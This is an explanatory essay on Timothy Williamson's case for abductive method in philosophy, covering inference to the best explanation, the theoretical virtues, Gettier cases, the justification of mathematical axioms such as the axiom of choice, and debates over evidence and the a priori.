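# Williamson's abductive method in philosophy: choosing between theories by simplicity, strength, unification and fruitfulness

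## What inference to the best explanation is, and what Williamson proposes

Timothy Williamson is a British philosopher, for many years Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, who has written on knowledge, vagueness, logic and metaphysics. He thinks philosophy is a science, though not a natural science, and that philosophers should choose between rival theories much as physicists or biologists do. In his view, they should ask which theory best accounts for the evidence, and count features such as simplicity and strength in a theory's favour. Philosophers call this method abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

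### Reasoning to an explanation

Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, means preferring the theory that, if true, would best explain the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example. Two friends, Tim and Harry, have quarrelled so badly that they no longer speak, and then someone reports seeing them jogging together. Most people would conclude that the two had made up. The report doesn't guarantee this, and no one has statistics on how often estranged friends who jog together have reconciled. People draw the conclusion because a reconciliation would explain the sighting better than anything else they can think of.

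Deduction works differently. If all As are Bs, and this thing is an A, then it is a B, whatever else we learn. But new information could easily undermine the inference about Tim and Harry. They might be former business partners who still have money to settle and decided to get the conversation over with while exercising. Anyone who learned this would have good reason to withdraw the conclusion, even though the original premises would still be true.

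Abduction also differs from generalising over instances. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then she very probably speaks both. This inference relies only on the frequency and doesn't require an explanation. The two kinds of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour might conclude that all elephants are grey, either by extending the count or because the generalisation would explain why the ones they saw were grey. But generalising over instances has a limit that matters a good deal for philosophy. As Williamson (2019) points out in *Armchair Philosophy*, it leads only to generalisations in the same terms as the data, whereas a deep theory usually introduces new terms. Dellsén (2024) gives a historical example in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*.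 Francis Bacon, who championed collecting observations and generalising from them, also believed that heat is the motion of parts of a body too small to see. Since no one could have observed a correlation between hot bodies and invisible moving parts, Bacon must have reached this belief by asking what would explain heat.

### From Peirce to Harman

The word "abduction" comes from the American pragmatist Charles S. Peirce (1839–1914). In his best-known statement of it, someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The pattern can support no more than suspicion, as Dellsén illustrates with burning. A flame goes out in a vacuum, which is what we should expect if burning is combination with oxygen, as Lavoisier held. We should also expect it if burning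 releases a substance, phlogiston, into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. Peirce's pattern gives reason to suspect that each hypothesis is true, even though they contradict each other. Most scholars therefore read him as describing how people come up with hypotheses worth considering, not how they should decide which to believe.

Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, gave the method its modern name and its modern use, choosing between hypotheses, in his 1965 article "The Inference to the Best Explanation". On Harman's account, one may infer a hypothesis when it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes a condition that follows from this. Since several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, one must be able to reject the alternatives before drawing the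 conclusion. The method is therefore comparative, and a theory must explain the facts better than its competitors do, which in practice means the competitors that somebody has thought of.

Philosophers disagree about whether to infer that the best explanation is true, or only that it is probably or approximately true. They also need to say what makes one explanation better than another. The usual answer appeals to the theoretical virtues, the features that count in favour of a theory over its rivals.

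### Williamson's proposal

Williamson set out his version in "Abductive Philosophy", published in *Philosophical Forum* in 2016. *Williamson on Abductive Philosophy* (Vienna Forum for Analytic Philosophy, 2017), by the organisers of a workshop on the paper, summarises his view that philosophers already use a broadly abductive method to some extent, and should use it more, more systematically and more consciously.

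The descriptive half of that claim is easy to support. David Lewis, whom Williamson regards as the leading analytic metaphysician of the late twentieth century, openly argued for his best-known theories in this way. Williamson had also been doing so for decades. Williamson (2022) recalls in *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, his book on philosophical method, that the overall case for classical logic in his 1994 book on vagueness was at bottom abductive. Yet the 2007 first edition of *The Philosophy of Philosophy* left abduction in the background. He noticed the gap in 2009, when he spent a week in Göttingen answering students' questions about the book and kept appealing to abduction. Since he used the method for years without giving it a proper place in his account of method, it is not surprising that other philosophers use it without naming it.

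Williamson also recommends a way of doing philosophy. He says a clear philosophical theory can consist of a few general principles that are consistent with one another and as informative, simple and elegant as possible. A philosopher can argue for such a theory by showing that its principles explain many things that had seemed unconnected. Williamson thinks mathematicians argue for their first principles in the same way. He calls these explanations constitutive rather than causal. For example, a theory of knowledge explains what knowing consists in, not what caused someone to know something.

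A philosopher who follows the recommendation compares theories for their fit with the evidence. Fit includes consistency with the evidence, but Williamson asks for more than that: a theory should also bring the evidence under illuminating and powerful generalisations. The philosopher then compares the theories on the virtues:

- *Strength* is how much a theory says, measured roughly by what follows from it. A theory of all knowledge is stronger than a matching theory of knowledge by eyesight.
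- *Simplicity* is a matter of how few independent assumptions, adjustable parts or exceptions a theory needs.
- *Elegance* is a near relation of simplicity, and harder to define. An elegant theory's principles fit together without clumsiness.
- *Avoidance of the ad hoc* means that a theory has no clause whose only purpose is to get round a known difficulty.
- *Unification* is the explanation of many apparently separate facts by the same few principles.
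- *Fruitfulness*, which abductive philosophers often add, is a theory's power to yield new results, questions and applications after someone has proposed it.

Elliott's *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism* separates two instructions that usually share the name "inference to the best explanation". The first is to favour the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true, and the second is to favour the one that has most of the virtues. Elliott argues that the two can lead to different choices, because the virtues do not indicate how well a theory would explain things if it were true. An intricate conspiracy, for example, lacks simplicity but would, if real, account for every detail of a crime. Williamson uses the name loosely and asks philosophers to compare theories on fit and on the virtues, so Elliott's point counts more against the name than against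 the practice. It does undermine one defence of the practice, which is that simple theories deserve belief because they explain better.

Williamson thinks that the virtues are a guide to truth. In *Reply to Sider*, he rejects the view that simple and unified theories are merely convenient tools, easier to teach and to calculate with. The paper answers the American philosopher Ted Sider, who accepts abduction in fundamental metaphysics but objects to some of Williamson's uses of it. The two agree that inquiry in these fields aims at truth. Williamson's example is a detective investigating what appears to be a local gang killing. The detective rightly ranks an elaborate plot by international Freemasons well below the mundane hypotheses, although the plot would break no law of physics. The detective wants to know who did it, and simplicity helps to answer that question.

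A theory can be simple in this sense and still posit many things. In the same paper Williamson notes that set theorists tend to favour new axioms that give them more sets, because the resulting theory is simpler, stronger and more unified. He would limit the number of things a theory posits only where doing so serves those wider virtues. The whole method depends on the virtues pointing towards truth, which is disputed.

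### Knowledge, and the case against justified true belief

The standard example of a philosophical theory that met a swift end is a theory of knowledge. It holds that a person knows something exactly when three conditions are met:

1. it is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person is justified in believing it.

The theory is attractive because it is short, covers every subject that anyone could know about, and explains several things at once, including why nobody knows a falsehood and why a lucky guess is not knowledge even when it is right.

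In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published a short paper describing cases in which someone meets all three conditions and still seems not to know. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, discusses a similar case. Mary's friend Nogot gives her good evidence that he owns a Ford. She concludes that he does, and hence that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot does not own a Ford, but another of her friends, Havit, does. Mary's belief that one of her friends owns a Ford is therefore true, and it is justified. Yet most philosophers who consider such cases judge that she does not know it, since what makes her belief true is unconnected to her reasons for holding it.

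Cases like Mary's rest on two assumptions. The first is that a belief can be justified but false, like Mary's belief about Nogot. The second is that if someone is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, they are justified in believing that too. Given both assumptions, anyone can make new cases by starting from a justified false belief and deducing something that happens to be true for an unrelated reason.

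The theory covers every possible case of knowledge, so a single possible case of justified true belief without knowledge refutes it, however simple the theory is and however much it explains. The critic need not offer a better theory. Generations of philosophers have learned to treat this kind of counterexample as the model of a decisive objection.

Economics works differently. In the early 1990s Williamson wrote two papers on the logic of knowledge with an economist, Hyun Song Shin, who once told him that Gettier's paper would have been unpublishable in economics. Economists assume that their models drastically simplify the world, so they expect mismatches between the two and give up a model only for a better one. Williamson was shocked, and wondered whether economists cared about truth. He later decided that they cared about it as much as philosophers did but pursued it less directly.

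Mary's case still matters, because if she does not know, the theory is false, however simple it is. Williamson himself still describes Gettier's paper as a refutation. But the quick argument does not settle whether a given verdict (a judgement about a real or imagined case, such as that Mary does not know) is correct, or what anyone should believe once the old theory has been rejected. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, grants that counterexamples "keep theorists honest" but warns that some apparent counterexamples, like fool's gold, are not genuine.

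The habit of refuting theories by single cases serves philosophers worst when they have to decide what to believe next, as Harman's own discussion shows. He explains Mary's case with the principle that reasoning cannot give a person knowledge if it essentially involves a false conclusion, even an intermediate one. Mary reasoned through the falsehood that Nogot owns a Ford. The principle is a real gain because it covers a large family of cases. But Harman also describes a library detective who sees Tom steal a book. Later, without the detective's knowledge, Tom's mother falsely testifies that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. Harman judges that the detective does not know that Tom took the book, although the detective's reasoning involved no falsehood. We could add the condition that there must be no evidence that would destroy the person's justification if the person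 learned of it, but this is too strong. If everyone at the hearing knows that the mother is a pathological liar, Harman judges that the detective does know, even though merely hearing of her testimony would still have shaken him.

Each case forces a change to the theory, and the revised theory then meets a new case. Harman admits that some readers will have trouble evaluating the later examples, and that it is very hard to find the general principles behind them. This should make a theorist cautious. The verdict about Mary is firm and widely shared, while the verdicts about the detective are much less so, yet a theorist who has to accommodate every verdict will add conditions to fit those about the detective as readily as to fit the one about Mary.

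The abductive method instead compares the candidate theories with one another. The three-condition theory is simple and strong but conflicts with the verdict about Mary. Harman's principle resolves that conflict by adding a condition, and his later cases give weaker support for adding more. Some philosophers think the three-condition theory should be reconsidered on these terms. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, argues that epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) should not treat its rejection as a firm constraint on their theories. This is a minority view, and Williamson's method does not require it. But the method does require anyone who rejects the three-condition theory to say which rival is better and what its drawbacks are.

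Someone who studies knowledge this way must first settle the evidence, both by deciding which verdicts to rely on and by looking beyond verdicts. Andow (2016), who proposes his own abductive model of philosophy in *Abduction by Philosophers*, lists other things that bear on a theory of knowledge, including how people use the word in different languages, what social purpose the concept serves, and how perception and testimony work. The inquirer then states the rival theories precisely enough to see what follows from each, and compares them on the virtues and on how well they fit the evidence. Finally, the inquirer asks how far to trust the result, given that the true theory may not have been among the candidates.

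## Choosing theories from the armchair, as mathematics does

Philosophers mostly lack the measurements that physicists usually have to test their theories against, but inference to the best explanation can work without a laboratory. Mathematics is the best example. Mathematicians rarely do experiments, yet they have to choose some of their principles by looking at what follows from them.

### Why mathematicians believe their axioms

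Mathematicians prove theorems by deducing them from earlier results and ultimately from axioms, which they accept without proof. On the traditional view, axioms need no support because they are obvious. Bertrand Russell had good reason to doubt this, because in 1901 he derived a contradiction from the seemingly obvious principle that every property determines a set of the things that have it. The principle implies that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, but such a set would be a member of itself exactly when it isn't. The German logician Gottlob Frege had based arithmetic on a principle of this kind, and when Russell wrote to tell him of the contradiction, Frege replied that arithmetic was tottering.

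But nobody stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Russell drew the lesson in a talk to the Cambridge Mathematical Club in March 1907. Patton (2017) discusses the talk at length in *Russell's Method of Analysis and the Axioms of Mathematics*. Using pages of difficult symbolic logic to "prove" that 2 + 2 = 4 looks absurd, since the conclusion is more certain than the premises. Russell answered that the derivation shows that the premises yield this truth, which is a reason to believe them. We tend to believe the premises "because we can see that their consequences are ...". He called this the regressive method, because it works back from results to principles, and he thought physicists supported their laws in the same way. For example, they believe Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism because observation bears out some of their consequences.

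Russell and Alfred North Whitehead gave a more exact test in *Principia Mathematica*, their attempt to derive mathematics from logic. They thought we have reason to accept an axiom when:

- many nearly indubitable propositions follow from it;
- nobody knows an equally plausible way for those propositions to be true if the axiom is false;
- nothing that is probably false follows from it.

Russell called this induction, but the second condition compares the axiom with its rivals, so "abduction" is the better word. Russell and Whitehead also counted the axiom's seeming obvious as evidence of the same sort, but only a little, since people have found things self-evident that turned out to be false.

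The logician Kurt Gödel endorsed Russell's comparison with laws of nature in 1944, and three years later he applied it to proposals for new axioms. He thought that mathematicians could accept even an axiom that was not at all obvious if it was successful. It might, for example, give easier proofs of results already provable without it, or condense many different proofs into one. Philosophers of mathematics now call this kind of support extrinsic, and they call support from the concept of a set intrinsic. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, argue that this distinction is badly drawn. Even so, the standard axioms need both kinds of support, as Maddy (1988) shows in *Believing the Axioms. I* by going through them one at a time. Set theorists defend the axiom that there is an infinite set, for instance, by pointing out that they could not define the real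 numbers without one.

### The axiom of choice

Mathematicians argued most fiercely over the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks exactly one member from each. Russell illustrated it with boots and socks. Someone with infinitely many pairs of boots can pick the left boot from every pair. The two socks in a pair have no such difference, so there is no rule for choosing one from each pair, but according to the axiom a selection still exists.

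The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the axiom in 1904 to prove that every set has a well-ordering, an ordering in which every non-empty subset has a first member. The proof caused an uproar. Zermelo replied in 1908 that mathematicians had long used the axiom successfully without stating it, and that they would hardly have done so unless it was self-evident. As Maddy recounts, the French analysts Baire, Borel and Lebesgue, who were among his severest critics, had relied on the axiom in their own work without noticing. Whitehead made the same mistake. In the summer of 1904, Russell checked a draft in which Whitehead seemed to prove a version of the axiom, and found that an earlier step had "surreptitiously assumed" it.

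*Intuition and Observation*, by Ash and Clarke-Doane, describes several consequences of the axiom of choice. Call a set countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The axiom implies that countably many countable sets together make up a countable set, and that any two sets are either equally large or one is larger than the other. Both results are what one would hope for. But the axiom also implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, without stretching, into two solid balls of the original size.

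The paradox seems to count against the axiom under Russell's third condition. Mathematicians could have adopted a weaker axiom that covers only countable collections. That would have kept the result about countable sets, but not the comparability of all sets, which is equivalent to the full axiom of choice given the other standard axioms. Most mathematicians kept the full axiom and gave up the assumption that every collection of points has a volume, which is what makes the paradox so shocking. Some of the pieces in the Banach–Tarski construction have no volume, so the construction doesn't violate the rule that the volumes of the parts add up to the volume of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel had removed another worry by proving in 1935 that adding the axiom to the other standard ones cannot introduce a contradiction unless they already contain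 one.

Russell remained doubtful. On Patton's reading, he came to think that mathematicians may need an axiom to recover certain results but do not have to believe that it is true. His caution is reasonable, because the regressive argument is very strong when it starts from 2 + 2 = 4, which everyone knows, but much weaker when it starts from the comparability of all infinite sets, which is hardly more certain than the axiom of choice.

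### Williamson's argument, and Dennett's reply

In "Armchair Philosophy", Williamson uses mathematics to answer people who think that philosophers can become rigorous only by adopting the methods of the natural and social sciences. He replies that mathematics is the most rigorous science, and people do it in armchairs. An obvious objection is that mathematicians have proofs and philosophers mostly don't. But proofs start from first principles, and Williamson thinks neither of the usual accounts of these works. Calling them true by definition only moves the question to the words used in the definitions. They are not beyond doubt either, since logicians who understood them well have doubted every one. So mathematicians already need abduction, and they use it without experiments. Williamson concludes that philosophers can do the same, which is why he can call philosophy a science but not a natural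 one. Philosophers call this kind of view anti-exceptionalism, because it holds that philosophy's method does not differ in kind from that of other sciences.

Williamson thinks the armchair is enough when the data already available there can rule out bad principles, as they often can in logic. It isn't always enough, since philosophers of time, for example, have to take account of special relativity. Those who say they care only about our experience of time, or how we talk about it, still have to take account of experimental psychology and linguists' work on tense. Nolan (2014), in *The A Posteriori Armchair*, adds that well-read philosophers can draw on a good deal of old science and history from the armchair. As far as he knows, no English-speaking political philosopher champions feudal aristocracy, and surely one reason is that they all know how feudal aristocracies turned out.

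The argument from mathematics shows that abduction is possible without experiments, but not that philosophers are good at it. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who worked closely with cognitive scientists, discusses how well they do it in *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?* (2019). He calls Williamson "mainly right" and compares good philosophy to theoretical physics, which people can do in an armchair if they know a lot about the phenomena. He worries about philosophers who lack this knowledge but collect the opinions they share with their colleagues, look for the neatest principles behind them, and believe they have found the real nature of space or causation. Dennett contrasts them with Patrick Hayes, who tried to state everyday beliefs about liquids as a system of axioms. Hayes only wanted to describe these beliefs clearly, and he knew they were partly false, since they imply that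 siphons are impossible. Someone who used abduction on the same beliefs and took the result for physics would have an elegant but false theory of liquids.

Williamson (2019), in *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology*, answers that the evidence for a philosophical theory has always included everything we know, not just shared opinions, and that it would be foolish to ignore relevant knowledge from natural science. Williamson and Dennett therefore agree on the principle. But Dennett was mainly complaining about what philosophers actually do, and the principle improves that only if they follow it.

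### Better models instead of new laws

In logic, it may be reasonable to hope for a few general principles without exceptions. Most of philosophy is about people, where exceptions are much harder to avoid. Biologists have the same problem. Not all tigers are striped, because some are albino, and not all have four legs. All tigers are animals, but that isn't very informative. Scientists who study such things often build models instead, which are precise descriptions of highly simplified, imaginary cases. Williamson (2018), in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method*, gives the example of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which relate the growth of a fox population to the number of rabbits, and the growth of the rabbit population to the number of foxes. The equations ignore nearly everything else about the animals and allow fractional numbers of them, such as 199.5 rabbits, but they correctly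 predict that the two populations will rise and fall at different times.

Philosophers use models too. In 1962 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published a logic of knowledge that uses possible worlds, or ways things could be. For each world, the model specifies which worlds a person's knowledge leaves open. The person knows something if it is true in all the worlds left open.

Suppose that Ann is looking at a distant tree. Its height is a whole number of metres, and she can judge it only to within one metre. If the tree is 11 metres tall, then for all she knows it might be 10, 11 or 12. It is at least 10 metres tall in all three cases, so she knows that it is at least 10. To know that she knows this, she would have to know it in all three cases. But if the tree were 10 metres tall, then for all she knew it might be only 9, so she would not know that it was at least 10. Therefore,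 when the tree is 11 metres tall, Ann knows that it is at least 10 metres tall without knowing that she knows this.

The model is false as a description of people. It makes Ann a perfect logician, because anything that follows from what she knows is true in every world her knowledge leaves open, so she knows that too. A philosopher who hunts for counterexamples could reject the model for this reason alone. But this simplification does not produce the result, since Ann fails to know that she knows even though her reasoning is flawless. The result does depend on the assumption that she has no better access to her own knowledge than her eyesight gives her. Philosophers who think that people who know something always know that they know it will want to challenge that assumption.

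Williamson now agrees with the economists that we should replace a model only with a better one, and adds that the new model should reproduce the old one's successes as well as handle its failures. He argues that philosophers who look only for universal laws overlook much of their own progress, since their models of knowledge and meaning are far better than those of 1950. Computer scientists and economists use models like Ann's. Rudolf Carnap, a German-born logician, interpreted "possibly" as "in some possible world", and linguists have built on his approach ever since.

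This is real progress, though it is harder to measure than progress in ecology, where researchers can test a model by counting foxes. We can usually test a model of knowledge only against our own verdicts, so we have to rely more on the theoretical virtues to judge whether one model is better than another. A model's usefulness in other fields is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter, because a computer scientist can use a model of knowledge to design a network without caring whether it is right about people.

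### Whether armchair abduction is a priori

Philosophers call a belief a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, and a posteriori if it does. The experience needed to learn the words doesn't count. We may need experience to learn what "sister" means, but we don't need to survey sisters to be justified in believing that they are siblings. Most writers on abduction consider it a posteriori, because whether simple theories tend to be true seems to depend on what the world is like.

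Biggs and Wilson (2017), in *The a priority of abduction*, disagree. They assume that abduction is justified and ask what could justify it. One rule of abduction is that, other things being equal, we should choose the theory with the fewest fundamental kinds of thing. Suppose we follow the rule and new evidence then favours the other theory. Biggs and Wilson say that the rule has not failed, because we lacked some of the evidence and other things were not equal. They conclude that experience cannot support the rule, since no experience could count against it. In later work, they add that we can use abduction on evidence we merely suppose. For example, before we know whether water and H₂O always occur together, we can judge that if they do, then water is H₂O. We then need experience only to find out whether they do.

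The argument about the rule would protect almost any rule, even a silly one. Suppose someone prefers, other things being equal, the theory whose author comes first in the alphabet. By the same reasoning, no evidence could count against that rule. Biggs and Wilson can reply that they only claimed to show what kind of justification abduction has, given that it has some. But inquirers always have to choose before all the evidence is in. Experience can teach them how often the simpler theory has held up later, and that seems relevant to whether they should keep choosing it. Hasan also thinks that abduction is justified a priori, but discusses a related objection in *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference*. If probabilities are frequencies, we have no a priori access to them, so it is hard to see how we could know a priori that the best explanation is probably true.

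Nolan thinks that much of what philosophers do in the armchair is a posteriori, including most of their use of the theoretical virtues. He considers the suggestion that a philosopher might get the data from experience but judge a priori which theory they favour, just as a statistician gets the figures from the world but may do the calculations a priori. Nolan doubts that the two steps can always be separated. A small child who touches a hotplate learns that it is dangerous, but could not have worked out beforehand that such an experience would justify that belief. Nolan admits that this reply is speculative. Biggs and Wilson would say that people may need experience to learn how to make an inference without needing it to justify the inference.

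His other reply is better. Between Copernicus and the generations after Newton, scientists learned from experience what good theories are like, and philosophers who appeal to simplicity today are partly relying on that record. Nolan sees a danger of circularity, since we could be rating highly only the theories we already liked. But the positions of the planets don't depend on what anyone thinks of simplicity, so the record is some evidence. It is much less clear how far this evidence applies to philosophy.

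Williamson thinks the distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge is superficial. The claim that anyone who looked out of Williamson's bedroom window would see a tree is clearly a posteriori. The same claim about anyone who looked around in the middle of a forest is much closer to a priori. The claim that you would see a tree *n* metres away with nothing in between is easier or harder to judge from an armchair depending on *n*. Long-forgotten experiences have shaped the skill we use to judge it, though we don't use any of them as evidence. Williamson also points out that we can make the same judgement by looking or by imagining. If we see someone set a watch at three o'clock by a clock that happens to have stopped at three, we judge that the person doesn't know the time. We use the same abilities to reach the same judgement if we only imagine the scene, so it would be odd if these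 were two deeply different kinds of knowledge.

Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, has long defended the distinction, and he and Williamson published a book of their exchanges, *Debating the A Priori*, in 2020. Boghossian's best-known defence is that anyone who understands the word "if" is thereby entitled to infer B from "if A, then B" and A, without any evidence from the senses, whereas understanding "tree" and "window" doesn't entitle anyone to a belief about what is outside Williamson's bedroom. Williamson objects that understanding a principle doesn't guarantee accepting it, since some experts understand the basic principles of logic and reject them. Boghossian can answer that those experts are entitled to accept the principles even though they don't. But then he still has to explain how understanding a principle could make it reasonable to believe, which is a large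 part of the original question.

Williamson's examples make it hard to classify judgements about imagined cases as a priori or a posteriori. They give us less reason to think that we know elementary logic in the same way as we know what is outside a window, since a distinction can have many borderline cases and still matter for the clear ones. A philosopher comparing two theories can usually leave the question open, because on Williamson's view everything we know is evidence, however we came to know it. Biggs and Wilson argue that even in logic, someone can choose between theories abductively and still regard the result as a priori, provided that the data are a priori too. The dispute matters more when we ask why we should trust simplicity at all, because if Nolan is right, simplicity's track record is important evidence.

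### Mathematicians agree and philosophers don't

The comparison with mathematics has an obvious weakness. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, and nearly all of them work with the same axioms, but philosophers agree on very few theories. The philosopher Anton Kuznetsov, who criticises the comparison in *Armchair science and armchair philosophy*, objected that mathematicians know all the basic laws of the systems they study. Williamson replied with the continuum hypothesis, according to which no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Either the hypothesis or its negation is therefore a basic law of set theory that we don't know.

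This is a good answer to Kuznetsov, but it concerns ignorance, not disagreement. Ash and Clarke-Doane are more helpful on disagreement. They argue that scientists agree on their observations, while mathematicians, like philosophers, disagree about the data their axioms should account for. They quote the philosopher George Boolos, who thought it not unreasonable to deny that every set has a set of all its subsets, although this is a standard axiom. Most mathematicians can ignore such disputes, because they can agree that a theorem follows from the axioms without agreeing that the axioms are true. So mathematics and philosophy may be more alike than they look when it comes to first principles. Williamson needs this similarity, but he also needs to avoid Ash and Clarke-Doane's conclusion that neither subject is objective, in the sense that both sides of a dispute may be right.

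Philosophers can reach some of the agreement that mathematicians have by stating their theories precisely enough that everyone can see what follows from them. This is partly why models like Ann's are useful. Data as good as the mathematicians' are harder to get. Russell could start from 2 + 2 = 4, but a philosopher has to start from verdicts such as the one about Mary and the Ford, some of which may be wrong.

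## Deciding what the evidence is, and finding errors in it

Before comparing theories, a philosopher has to decide what evidence the theories must explain. People who disagree about a theory often disagree about the cases used to test it, and a verdict on a case can be false even when nearly everyone shares it. Williamson's earlier work on this subject is mainly about what evidence is. His 2024 book, *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, is more about how the verdicts we start from can be mistaken.

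### Evidence as knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson proposed that a person's evidence is everything that person knows and nothing else (E = K). Since nobody can know a falsehood, all evidence is true, and any theory inconsistent with the evidence is false. Most of our evidence is about the world rather than ourselves. If someone sees a table, their evidence includes the fact that there is a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts E = K with the view of Earl Conee and Richard Feldman that a person's evidence consists only of their current mental states. On that view, the evidence of someone who sees a table is something like the fact that they seem to see one.

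Weatherson (2009), in *Evidence Neutrality*, says the mental-state view is attractive because it makes it easy to see how someone under an illusion can have the same kind of evidence as someone who sees properly. But then philosophers have to explain how anyone gets from facts about their own mind to facts about tables, which they have been trying to do since Descartes.

Philosophers face the same choice when they use imagined cases. Suppose Mary is right that one of her friends owns a Ford but wrong about which friend. The evidence against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief could be the fact that Mary doesn't know, or the fact that we are inclined to judge that she doesn't know. Philosophers call this inclination an intuition. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), Williamson argued that when we have an intuition we are just using our ordinary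 capacity for judgement, and that we call it an intuition when we have started to doubt that capacity. In *Evidence in Philosophy*, a chapter of *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he argued that evidence in philosophy consists mostly of facts about the subject matter. If our evidence were only that we are inclined to judge that Mary doesn't know, we would still have to get from this fact about us to a conclusion about knowledge, and he thinks "that gap is not easily bridged".

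The opposite view also undermines itself if we take it far enough. Suppose we may believe only that we make certain judgements, and whatever helps to explain why we make them. This principle does not help to explain why anyone makes any judgement, so by its own standard we may not believe it.

Weatherson agrees, but doubts that many philosophers hold such an extreme view. One argument for vegetarianism has the premise that people don't need meat for a healthy diet. The evidence for this comes from nutrition science, and nobody would be impressed to hear that it is intuitively true. But Weatherson thinks that intuitions might still provide much of the evidence in other cases, and compares them to testimony. If a trusted friend tells you that Celtic won, it is natural to say that your evidence is that your friend said so, and this strongly supports the conclusion.

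E = K doesn't exclude this possibility. We usually know what our intuitions are, so the fact that we have them is part of our evidence. *Evidence and Intuition* (2012) defends the view that intuitions are crucial evidence in philosophy and argues that it is compatible with E = K. But the fact that Mary doesn't know is much stronger evidence than the fact that we judge that she doesn't. It refutes the theory, whereas our judgment could be wrong.

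### When the other side rejects the evidence

Williamson thinks philosophers fall back on intuitions as evidence because so much of philosophy is debate. If your opponent denies that Mary lacks knowledge, it seems unfair to cite her lack of knowledge as evidence, but you can both agree that most people judge that she lacks it. Philosophers who do this rely on what he calls Evidence Neutrality, the idea that a community of inquirers can always, in principle, agree on what counts as evidence.

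Williamson rejects the principle that evidence must be neutral, because it would let one stubborn person deprive everyone else of evidence by refusing to accept it. Someone who doubts all reasoning, for instance, leaves too little common ground for anyone to argue against them, but this doesn't show that the rest of us have no evidence that reasoning works. David Lewis took the same attitude to philosophers who accept some contradictions. He conceded that he could not defend himself against them under the normal rules of debate, and concluded that philosophers don't always have to be ready to do so.

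Weatherson replies that such extremists may accept our premises and reject only our ways of reasoning from them. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise grants that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but keeps asking Achilles for a further premise before accepting *q*. The two agree on the evidence and disagree about what follows. This may be right about the tortoise, but it doesn't fit the dispute about Mary, where one side denies what the other offers as evidence.

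So Williamson advises reasoning from what you know, whether or not your opponent accepts it. You may still need common ground to persuade your opponent, but that is a different task. The advice is sound, but it doesn't help people who only think they know. Someone who is confident of a false verdict will treat it as evidence and reject a true theory that conflicts with it.

### How one mistake can sink a true theory

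Williamson (2023) sets out to solve this problem in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of the 2024 book. He uses "data" for verdicts and other reports that we take as a starting point. A verdict is like an attempted measurement. A thermometer reading is an attempt to find out the temperature, and a verdict on Mary is an attempt to find out whether she knows. Such attempts can fail, so data can be false, although evidence cannot. We should treat data as evidence at first, but be ready to change our minds.

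Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call a method error-fragile if a single mistake can have disastrous results. Scientists would be using such a method if they permanently abandoned a theory as soon as anyone reported an observation that conflicted with it, because one faulty instrument could make them reject a true theory. In practice, scientists repeat the experiment and check the apparatus. If the result still conflicts with the theory, they may keep the theory until someone finds a better one, as economists do with models.

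Philosophers are slightly less reckless than the imaginary scientists, because they rarely reject a theory on one person's word. They generally accept a verdict only when most people working on the subject have found it convincing themselves. But once they accept it, many treat the theory as refuted.

This would be safe only if every accepted verdict were true. Epistemologists have collected scores of cases. Suppose there are sixty, and that each verdict has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all sixty are right is then 0.95 to the power of 60, which is less than 5 per cent. Real errors are not independent, so this figure isn't a serious estimate, but it shows how a set of individually reliable verdicts can easily include a false one, in which case any theory that agrees with all of them is false.

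Williamson wants a method that lets us find errors after we have made them. Thinking harder about each case may not reveal them, because philosophers have thought about the famous cases for decades and have probably caught most of the careless mistakes. If a verdict comes from a faulty rule of thumb, thinking harder may only mean applying the rule more carefully.

### Whether other people reach the same verdicts

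Experimental philosophers look for errors by presenting short stories like Mary's to people with no philosophical training and asking whether the character knows. In 2001 Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published preliminary results suggesting that verdicts on Gettier cases vary between cultures. This was alarming because it meant that philosophers might have refuted a theory using verdicts specific to their own culture.

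The result did not hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Weinberg reports in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* that they found a fairly stable tendency for people to deny knowledge in these cases. Williamson thinks the same is true of most thought experiments. He says the trend in recent studies is that lay people agree with professional philosophers "fairly well", regardless of ethnicity and gender, once researchers apply the normal controls of experimental psychology, such as checking that participants have understood the story.

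People agree more about some cases than others. In one well-known case, a man looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn, unaware that the area is full of fake barns that look just like it from the road. Many philosophers have taken it for granted that he doesn't know it is a barn. But studies by Colaço and colleagues in 2014 and by Turri and colleagues in 2015 found little evidence that people in general share this verdict, and a few philosophers had already questioned it without running experiments. Weinberg also lists many irrelevant factors that affect verdicts in one area of philosophy or another, including the order in which people read the cases and the font. He concludes that Gettier cases are less clear than philosophers have assumed, although he still thinks our verdicts on cases are fairly reliable overall.

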